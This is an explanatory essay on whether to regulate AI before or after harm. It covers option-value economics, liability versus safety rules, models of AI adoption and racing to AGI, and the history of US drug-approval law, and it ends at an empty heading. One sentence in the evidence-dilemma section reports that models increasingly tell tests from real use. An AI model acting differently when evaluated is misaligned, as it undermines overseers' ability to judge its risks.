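# Regulating AI before or after harm: lessons from medicines, aviation, nuclear power and the internet

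## Acting before harm and acting after it

Governments regulate a dangerous technology by setting binding rules on how people may develop, sell or use it. Regulation is anticipatory if a government adopts the rules before the harm they address has visibly occurred, and reactive if it adopts them in response to harm or an incident that has already happened. Legislators have faced this choice with medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and the internet. They now face it with artificial intelligence (AI), above all with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

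Most rules seem to have come after the harm. The October 2026 *Los Angeles Times* piece *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues that regulation of technology almost always arrives well after the damage. In one of its examples, doctors had identified black lung, a miners' disease caused by coal dust, by the middle of the nineteenth century, but US federal oversight of the dust began in 1969. Such examples don't show how often regulation comes late, though, because they leave out any disasters that early rules prevented.

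Many rules fall somewhere between the two definitions. A legislature may act after a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), after an accident in another country, or in response to laboratory results. It also matters when a rule applies to a particular product. If a parliament passes a drug-approval law because a medicine has poisoned people, the law is a reaction to harm. But every company that later develops a drug must satisfy the regulator before selling it, so for those drugs the law acts in advance. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is usually far older than the technology, but nobody has to pay until harm has occurred.

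Some writers use "anticipatory regulation" in another sense, to describe how regulators learn and adjust, whether or not a binding rule comes before the harm. Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* (2017), for example, applies the phrase to guidelines, rules that regulators keep revising, and "sandboxes", in which new firms try out products in close contact with a regulator.

### The tools, from research limits to liability

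A government can act earliest by limiting research. It can withhold money, attach conditions to grants or impose a moratorium on a line of experiments. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies manage dangerous innovations, explains that such limits can work even when little is known, because public funders already review proposals and the researchers form small, closely connected communities. In AI, the comparable stage is the training run, the long computation that produces a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a sequence in which companies first notify the government of planned frontier runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually may need approval. Private companies pay for most of these runs, so a government cannot stop them just by withholding grants.

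Pre-market approval applies once a product exists but before anyone may sell or use it. The developer bears the burden of proof and must first give a regulator evidence of safety that it accepts. Nuclear operators, for example, must supply a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The regulatory delay cost is the benefit lost when a rule such as this keeps a useful product off the market or delays it.

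Technical standards prescribe how makers must build a product or how well it must perform. Makers do not need separate permission for each new item, but the standards go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, gives the example of AI rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by using more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count.

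Disclosure rules make firms tell a regulator or the public what they know, such as test results and safety plans. Whistleblower protections also help bring out this information, without relying on management to release it. Disclosure costs a company far less than approval does, but it does not by itself keep dangerous products off the market. Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily, though Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

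Incident reporting collects accounts of accidents and near misses while a technology is in use, so that others can learn from them. It falls between acting before harm and acting after it, since a near miss may be reported before anyone has suffered harm. It depends on people's willingness to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions the fatigue that sets in when people must report too much and the immunity provisions of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. For AI, Bengio and colleagues find that there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to say with confidence how far companies' current practices reduce risk.

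A recall can take a defective product out of use only if somebody can still reach the product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, though this disrupts the businesses that have built on it. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, because anyone can download the model and run their own copy.

Liability applies after harm occurs, but it can influence a firm from the beginning, because a firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take care. It also doesn't require the government to understand the technology in advance. But it works only if courts can trace the harm to someone and the firm can pay. Bengio and colleagues doubt that courts can always trace harm from AI, because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis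 of insurance for frontier AI, calls a firm's inability to pay "judgment-proofness". For example, a company with $10 billion in assets that causes $100 billion of damage can lose only the $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to guard against the rest.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston in Birmingham, gave the standard argument against waiting until harm is clear before choosing how to regulate. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The technology becomes harder to change as other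 systems, firms and habits come to depend on it, which economists call lock-in and Collingridge called entrenchment.

The motor car, whose development Collingridge reviewed, caused some harms that were obvious early and others that were understood only decades later. In July 1908 the House of Lords debated the nuisance of cars in country districts. According to Hansard (1908), the official record of Parliament, Lord Willoughby complained mainly about dust, but he also cited 215 deaths in a year's newspaper reports. Lord Montagu, a keen motorist, put the number of cars in Britain at roughly 60,000. The scientist Arie Haagen-Smit traced smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust only in the 1950s, when millions of cars were already on the road. Parliament could have dealt with exhaust fumes far more cheaply in 1908, had it known of any reason to. Even at 60,000 cars, however, Montagu was warning that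 drastic legislation would hit many workers and a large amount of capital.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, points out that he did not conclude that control is hopeless. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He also thought competition dangerous, because firms or nations racing to develop one option stop considering the others. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that writers constantly cite the dilemma but seldom mention this advice.

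A more basic objection is that the dilemma ties together two things that can vary separately. *Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes the knowledge needed to choose a response from the capacity to carry it out. When a new machine carries a familiar risk, such as a pollutant from combustion, regulators know a good deal from the start. In other cases knowledge is poor but control is strong, because a few competent organisations run the dangerous plant and hardly anyone opposes strict rules. The worst cases are those in which both are weak. The article puts diffuse, hard-to-define technologies in this group and gives artificial intelligence as an example.

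### The evidence dilemma

For AI, Bengio and colleagues restate the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The emphasis differs slightly from that of Collingridge, who feared that the technology would become hard to change, because here the rules may become hard to change as well.

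Regulating AI before it causes harm is difficult partly because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Test results from before a model's release also do not reliably predict its usefulness or risks afterwards, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A regulator who insists on early evidence may therefore get misleading evidence. The evidence is solid for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses, but for capabilities that may come later, which anticipatory rules would have to address, it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

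People disagree about how much evidence a government should ask for. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard leads to the systematic neglect of certain risks. They add that calls for "evidence-based" policy were used as a delaying tactic in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. This history is a good reason to ask who is calling for more evidence, but it can't settle whether a particular AI risk is real, since people have also raised alarms about harms that never happened.

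### Three positions

One camp wants proof of safety first. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a training run should not go ahead unless regulators can be assured that its risks are low enough. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which trains frontier AI models, called in mid-2026 for binding regulation like that for cars, airplanes and drugs. A *Los Angeles Times* columnist reports the view that regulation might come too late to be effective if it lags, but suspects that the companies want only regulation they have designed themselves. Whoever designs it, this approach needs regulators who can recognise proof of safety, which is hard because present tests are weak.

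A second camp would wait for problems to appear in use and then fix them. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, came close to this position in an October 2026 interview, favouring a "lighter touch" and saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. The philosopher Max More has criticised precaution in general, saying it is good only for stopping progress. Acting after harm can still be strict. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that product liability and tort law already cover AI companies and that policymakers should look to those laws first. This approach assumes that society can bear and correct the early harms.

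Others would focus on detecting problems early and responding quickly, which is the position closest to Collingridge's own. *Regulating for the future*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), criticises governments' "regulate-and-forget" habit and recommends an "adapt-and-learn" approach, in which they systematically scan for new developments and regularly revise the rules. Ho, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, ask how policy can help produce evidence faster, so that governments spend less time in the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe the related aim of societal resilience, which means strengthening infrastructure and institutions so that they can absorb the incidents that other safeguards fail to prevent. But the OECD finds that its members still lag in checking how their rules have worked, and a fast response does little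 against sudden, irreversible harm.

### Four technologies and five kinds of evidence

Governments timed their rules for medicines, aviation, nuclear power and the internet very differently, which makes the four worth comparing. Medicines are the leading case of pre-market approval. Aviation combines licensing with a long practice of learning from crashes and near misses. Governments licensed nuclear power from the start, but largely decided to wait before regulating the internet. The four also differ in how much regulators knew and how much they could control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* places nuclear power and aviation among the systems that regulators controlled strongly despite imperfect knowledge. The internet, with its many uses and users, looks more like the diffuse technologies that the article considers hardest to manage. People who argue about AI still make these comparisons,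 as Amodei did with airplanes and drugs, so it is useful to know how well they hold. The four are not a fair sample, because all of them reached wide use, and a technology stifled by early rules would leave much less of a record.

Five kinds of evidence help answer the question of when to regulate. Economic models can show under what assumptions acting early is worthwhile, for instance how irreversible a harm has to be, but they cannot show that those assumptions are true of AI. Case histories show how a rule came about and what followed it, but they provide only weak evidence of what would have happened without it. When the feared accident is rare, a few decades without one may be due to luck rather than good rules.

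Studies of disasters and lawmaking cover many events, so they can test whether and how often harm leads to new laws, but they don't test whether those laws are good. Experiments on voters can isolate a cause because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads or sees. They can show whether people give politicians credit for preventing a disaster, though answers in a study may not carry over to an election. The record of AI policy from 2023 to 2026 is the only direct evidence of how governments handle this technology, but it covers too few years to show much about what their rules achieve.

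## Economic models of when to act early

### The value of waiting

Waiting has value when a decision is permanent and better information is coming. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced this idea through work on wild land. Economists now call it option value or quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

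Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version of the model, with one tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land now, develop it later or leave it wild, but cannot restore it after developing it. At the start of the second period the owner learns which use is better. Suppose development will then turn out to be worth either 100 more than preservation or 60 less, with equal chances. The average is a gain of 20, and an owner who looks only at averages expects no more than that. But an owner who has waited can develop in the good case and leave the land alone in the bad one, which is worth 50 on average. The difference of 30 is the option value:

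option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes. The result is never negative, because an owner who learns something before choosing can always ignore it.

An irreversible step can still be the right one. In this example the owner should develop at once if doing so earns more than 30 in the first period. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced a dispute over the 1974 result to confusion between the option value, which is never negative, and the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be. Waiting gains nothing unless the owner expects to learn something before the second period.

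Fisher shows that the land problem is mathematically the same as a firm's decision whether to sink money into a factory. The same reasoning applies to a safety rule that makes every plant install equipment with no other use, because the plants cannot recover the cost if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A government that expects to know more soon therefore has a reason to wait.

The argument reverses when a technology does harm that people cannot recover from, because letting it spread is then the permanent step and restricting it keeps the choice open. Most governments face both problems, since rules impose costs that cannot be recovered and technologies do some lasting damage, so they have to judge which loss would be larger. Later theorists asked whether irreversibility also favours caution when the choice is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect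 Revisited* finds that it does so in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

### A worked example

Suppose an early rule costs $10 billion, counting both what firms spend on compliance and the benefits the public loses through delay. The technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the government has waited, people suffer harm worth L billion dollars before a late rule stops it. Firms then pay $20 billion to retrofit what they have already built, and the country still pays the $10 billion for the rule. The expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is 0.1 × (L + 20 + 10).

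| Expected cost | L = 50 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Early rule that stops all the harm | 10 | 10 |
| Early rule that stops half the harm | 12.5 | 20 |
| Waiting | 8 | 23 |

When the harm is 50, waiting is cheaper, even though it leaves a one-in-ten chance of an avoidable disaster. Waiting saves 9 on average, because nine times out of ten the government never needs the rule, while the harm and the retrofitting cost an average of 7. When the harm is 200, those costs average 22 and the early rule is much cheaper. The two policies cost the same when the harm is 70.

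These figures assume that the early rule works perfectly, which is unlikely when officials write it before anyone has seen the danger. If it stops only half the harm, its expected cost at L = 200 is 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 20. It still beats waiting, but its advantage shrinks from 13 to 3, and the break-even harm doubles from 70 to 140. This calculation also assumes that the government does nothing more once the danger appears. If firms must then retrofit and the government must pay for a second rule, the expected cost rises to 23, the same as waiting.

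For very large harms, the calculation depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If L is 10,000, a perfect early rule is worth its cost when the chance of danger is above roughly 1 in 1,000, and a rule that stops half the harm is worth it above roughly 1 in 500. So a poor rule can be worth having against a catastrophe even if it would waste money against an ordinary accident. But regulators cannot learn from past accidents whether the chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, and anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can justify almost any rule this way. The cost of the rule is also hard to estimate. For medicines it includes the harm to patients who wait for a useful drug, and for nuclear power it includes part of the price of a reactor.

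### When lawsuits are not enough

In the example with L = 200, the expected harm is 20, so a firm that is certain to be sued and able to pay would spend 10 to prevent it, even without a rule. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, journal article 1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined when this incentive fails. He gives four factors for choosing between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

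Firms tend to know their own plants better than officials do, which usually favours liability over regulation. The companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), assumes that the regulator knows how risks vary across an industry but cannot tell which firm poses which risk. The regulator therefore sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. The error is small if the firms pose similar risks. Sometimes the regulator knows more, for example about a hazard common to the whole industry, and a rule can then correct for firms that underestimate it.

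The ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit both affect how much a firm expects to lose. In Shavell's model a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q the chance that victims sue, h the harm and y the firm's assets. Suppose the firm in the example has assets of only 50 and there is an even chance that nobody sues, perhaps because the harm is hard to trace. It then expects to pay 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5, and it will not spend 10 to avoid that. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, notes that courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages, which here would mean doubling them. That would not help in this case, because the firm still has only 50 to lose.

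Running costs are less one-sided. Liability costs money only after someone is harmed, while a regulator must inspect everyone, safe or not. But each lawsuit is expensive. On Shavell's figures, legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell concluded in the journal article that countries choose fairly sensibly, leaving most everyday accidents to the courts and imposing rules on serious threats to health and the environment. He also found that using both liability and rules is often best. Fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the rule requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard and burden the safer firms less. But liability adds nothing to the rule if firms have too few assets or too little fear of being caught.

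In this framework a rule makes up for weak incentives. Schwartzstein and Shleifer add that a rule can encourage useful activity. Fear of lawsuits may stop a firm from going ahead with an innovation that is worth more to society than to the firm. More firms will go ahead if regulators judge the risk in advance and firms that meet their standard face smaller penalties or none.

Shavell compared two legal tools, not the effects of adopting a safety rule before or after a disaster. His conditions still bear on timing because they identify the cases in which a government that has not yet adopted a rule cannot rely on the courts to keep firms careful. The worst of these cases is a harm much larger than any firm's assets, where waiting also costs the most in the worked example.

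### Learning from time or from use

In the land model, the owner learns just by waiting. Two recent models of AI support opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt it, largely because only one assumes that people can learn about AI this way.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none will. A sector should switch once the immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from being unable to switch back, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first, and the rest should follow as confidence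 grows.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The estimated chance of disaster then falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users two months after its launch.

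Two things explain the result that a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and fast growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. The result holds only when the damage is large. If a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the value the technology produces there, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

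Private firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each one. They also study a simpler policy that bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and leaves the others free to use it. They prove that some version of this policy improves on doing nothing whenever regulators can tell roughly which sectors are dangerous.

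The model's case for delay depends on the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early adoption might speed up learning.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only through use. His model has two periods, and wider adoption in the first makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average, but full use reveals whether it is harmful. If it is, society drops it, and if it is harmless, as it is 60% of the time, society gains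 1 in the second period. Counting the second period at 90% of the first, that possible gain is worth 0.54 on average, so the trial gains 0.34 overall. Society should therefore adopt AI quickly to learn whether it is harmful, even when it expects a loss in the first period.

The conclusion changes if adoption is permanent. In the same example, full use would then lose 0.38 over the two periods, and never starting would be better. Gans finds that optimists should slow down in this case, since they risk getting stuck with something harmful. Pessimists may still want a limited trial. If the chance of damage were 34% instead of 40%, for instance, the best first step would be to adopt AI in roughly half of its possible uses.

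The prospect of learning about AI by using it justifies rapid adoption most clearly when society can reverse course. If people can instead learn about AI as time passes, without using it, that prospect justifies delay only when adoption cannot be undone. Gans finds that when adoption can be undone, this kind of learning gives no reason either to hurry or to wait.

The worked example can also include learning. Suppose regulators could hold the technology back, at a cost of 5, while researchers ran a test that would reveal any danger. The expected cost would be 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6, which is lower than the cost of an immediate rule or of waiting for harm at either value of L. If only real use can reveal the danger, the delay still costs 5 but the government learns nothing from it.

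Fisher and Hanemann discussed the same disagreement in 1985, in the case of land development. They observed that only drilling can show whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the forest. They treated whether learning requires development as a question of fact, to be settled case by case. They added that the amount of development needed to learn anything also matters, and that a few exploratory wells may be enough.

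It seems right to settle the dispute over AI separately for each kind of harm. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well where a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, as with drugs or building materials, and less well where people change their behaviour in response, as with social media or AI in schools. So a government might reasonably require tests before release for one kind of harm and rely on a limited release for another. A limited release is useful only if a small number of users is enough to reveal the harm and the harm stays small in the meantime.

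### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader argument for learning through use in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He contrasted anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and recover from them. He thought governments relied far too much on anticipation.

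Wildavsky argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, so a government that tries to prevent all of them will spend most of its money on the wrong ones and still miss those that nobody predicted. He also held that the same thing usually brings both safety and danger. A new drug or machine carries risks but may remove older and larger ones, and a regulator who demands proof of harmlessness before any trial loses those benefits as well as the knowledge that trials produce. He preferred to build up general resources such as wealth, knowledge and flexible organisations, which help against unforeseen dangers. He accepted acting in advance where a danger is likely and people understand how to prevent it.

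In the worked example, resilience lowers L. If better hospitals, backup systems and emergency services cut the harm from 200 to 60, the expected cost of waiting falls from 23 to 9, and the early rule, which costs 10, is no longer worthwhile. For this one danger, those services might cost more than the rule. But they also help with floods, epidemics and other technologies, which a rule aimed at one hazard does not. The case for resilience is therefore strong when a society faces many moderate and poorly understood risks.

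Trial and error fails when the first failure is unrecoverable, because someone has to survive the error, notice the cause and try something else. Gans's model likewise has a second period in which society uses what it learned in the first, and a disaster that destroys the capacity to respond removes that period. Wealth doesn't help either if the disaster destroys it. People still disagree about which technologies can fail in this way. Wildavsky's warning about imagined dangers applies here too, because nobody can confirm by experience that a technology can fail this way until it is too late.

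### Competitors and warning disasters

People who favour waiting often assume that a smaller accident will come first and frighten everyone into caution. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to doubt this when rivals are racing. His model has two players, such as the United States and China, competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. Their payoffs are:

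leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each player from a catastrophe, I the leader's investment and S the follower's share of the prize. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following.

Suppose V is 100, π is one half, D is 150, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects to lose 35 and the follower 75. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed the system. If a serious accident then persuades everyone that a catastrophe would be twice as damaging, D rises to 300, and the leader expects to lose 110 and the follower 150. Leading is still better by 40, so the race continues as before.

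The accident may even speed up the race. If each player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, it has an extra incentive to finish first, which grows with D. If it believes its system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, the extra incentive is 15 when D is 150 and 30 when D is 300.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy its system anyway. Tan contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND, a research institute, in 2025. In their model, the players choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says his model describes a race already under way. Which model fits therefore depends on whether rivals can still make a credible agreement to hold back.

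Tan also treats a warning disaster as information about how bad a catastrophe would be. The players might instead learn from it that their systems are less safe than they had thought. This would lower π, which does not cancel out. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example, the advantage of leading falls from 40 to 20, and below 0.1 it disappears. Tan's equations therefore imply that an accident that shook developers' confidence in their own systems would slow the race somewhat, even without a new law.

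Otherwise, Tan argues, a warning disaster slows competitors only if it changes their payoffs, for instance by prompting governments to share out the prize or penalize only the leader. In the example, a deposit of 80 that the leader loses if its system proves unsafe would cancel the advantage of going first. The deposit would have to be twice D to make the leader as cautious as society would want in every case, and Tan admits that no company or state could post that much against global ruin. He expects deposits to work best against severe but survivable accidents, and governments would have to collect them before anyone deployed the system.

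## Medicines: approval rules written after poisonings

The United States built its system for approving medicines through three laws, passed in 1906, 1938 and 1962. The last two were passed shortly after disasters. Congress was already considering a reform bill when each disaster happened, so the later changes to those bills help show what effect the disasters had.

### What the 1906 law left out

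The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs from trade between states. Cavers explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that a company could still sell a lethal drug if the drug met its own stated standard of strength and carried an honest label. Companies did not have to test a drug or get permission before selling it.

Worthless cures were also hard to stop. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered false statements about what a drug was, but not about what it cured. Congress responded in 1912 by banning "false and fraudulent" claims. This made little difference, because prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive (Lehnhard, 1973, *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*). The maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics, was acquitted under this rule. The extract did no harm in itself, but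 a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced a bill to replace the 1906 Act. It would have let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seize any drug that was dangerous when used as directed on the label, but it did not require approval before sale. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill, thought that a licensing system would protect consumers much better but that Congress would never have accepted one.

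Even the milder bill met five years of resistance. Drug makers objected to it, newspapers feared losing advertising revenue, and apple growers disliked its controls on insecticide residues. The 1936 version failed because the House and Senate could not agree which agency should police advertisements.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company's pharmacist had checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. According to Cavers, animal tests or a search of published research would have revealed the danger. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the product killed 71 adults and 34 children.

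The FDA tracked down almost all of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed, but it could seize the product only because the label was false. An "elixir" had to contain alcohol, and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal grounds for seizing it.

Cavers thought the deaths could well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the pending bills, since these let the FDA act only against drugs already on sale. Copeland therefore introduced a separate measure barring companies from shipping a new drug between states until the government had found it safe. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. Congress put a similar House version into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed in June. The disaster thus led Congress to require approval before sale, which the drafters had considered politically impossible in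 1933.

It is less clear how much the deaths sped up the law. They clearly moved legislators, but there is much less sign that voters pushed those legislators to act. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act, describes the standard story about such laws, in which a dramatic event rouses the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. The FDA's own history, *Part II*, credits public outcry with driving the bill through Congress. But Cavers, writing within months of the events, said there had seldom been any doubt that some law would pass, and he thought the public had barely noticed. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to ask the FDA what had happened to the bill.

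### Thalidomide and the value of an old law

Under the 1938 Act a company had to send the FDA its evidence that a new drug was safe. The company could begin selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, and the agency could extend that period to 180 days. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a recently hired medical officer, began reviewing an application for thalidomide, a sedative. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*.

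Kelsey decided the company's studies were incomplete and did not support its claims. Each time she asked for more evidence, the company had to resubmit its application, which restarted the review period. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* says she and a few colleagues kept the drug off the market until November 1961. By then, doctors in Europe had linked it to severe birth defects. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports more than 10,000 affected children in 46 countries and an estimated 17 in the United States.

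Congress passed the 1938 Act in response to a poisoning by a toxic solvent, diethylene glycol, but the Act also let Kelsey keep thalidomide, a sedative that injures unborn children, off the market. It applied to both because it required a company to show that its product was safe, without naming a particular hazard. If Congress had only banned diethylene glycol from medicines, Kelsey would have had no power to hold thalidomide back.

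But the barrier was weaker than this outcome suggests. According to a Cato Institute article (2024), the FDA never rejected thalidomide. It was still reviewing the drug when the news came from Europe, and there is no reason to think the agency would not have approved it eventually. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, attributes the escape to luck and to a degree of courage that no system should count on. The 1938 Act gave Americans time to learn from what happened to patients in other countries. This is learning from use, as in Gans's model, except that other people bore the risk. If every country had waited, only better tests could have revealed the harm.

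The Act also had a large gap, because it exempted drugs that doctors were trying out for research, and hardly anyone supervised this research. Seidman reports that the company sent over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 624 of them pregnant. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten babies whose mothers had taken these tablets in the first three months of pregnancy were born deformed.

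### The 1962 amendments

This time, the bill already before Congress was mainly about money. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on drug prices and marketing in 1959. A major theme, as the economist Sam Peltzman recounts in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), was that companies were selling new drugs of doubtful value at unusually high prices. A drug company's former medical director told the senators that firms "market so many of their failures". Kefauver wanted the government to check whether new drugs worked.

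Peltzman doubts that Congress would have required proof that drugs work without the thalidomide disaster. Yet the requirement had little to do with the disaster, because the problem with thalidomide was the deformities it caused, not a failure to work as a sedative. The 1962 law's controls on experimental drugs address the disaster more directly. Companies now had to tell the FDA how they planned to test a drug on people, and doctors had to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions. None of the main changes that Lehnhard lists limits prices, which had been Kefauver's original concern.

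Over the three laws, the burden of proof moved from the government to the maker:

| | 1906 Act | 1938 Act | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell a new drug | Not needed | Automatic after 60 to 180 days unless the FDA objected | Only once the FDA approves |
| Safety | No ban on harmful drugs | Maker had to show it | Maker must show it |
| Effectiveness | From 1912, government had to prove fraud | Government had to prove a claim false or misleading | Maker must show it |
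| Tests on patients | No federal rules | Almost no supervision | FDA reviews the plan |
| After sale | FDA could seize mislabelled or substandard drugs | FDA had to prove a drug unsafe to remove it | Makers must report harm, and the FDA can act when safety is in doubt |

### How approval works now

People who propose an "FDA for AI" usually mean the process that followed from the 1962 law. A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which normally have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they usually give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

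The company then applies for permission to sell the drug for a stated use. It must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the law defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, since no effective drug is harmless. It therefore accepts far worse side effects from a leukaemia treatment than from a sleeping pill.

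Since 1992 the FDA has also offered accelerated approval. According to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a company can seek this approval using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict the drug's benefit. A cancer trial, for example, might record whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Patients get the drug sooner, but they take it before that trial has shown whether it helps them.

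Trials before approval cannot find every danger. If a drug kills 1 patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial giving it to 3,000 people will include no such death. Companies must therefore report harmful effects after sale, and the FDA can change the label or withdraw its approval. Before 1962, a company that learned its product was hurting people did not have to tell the FDA.

### What delay costs

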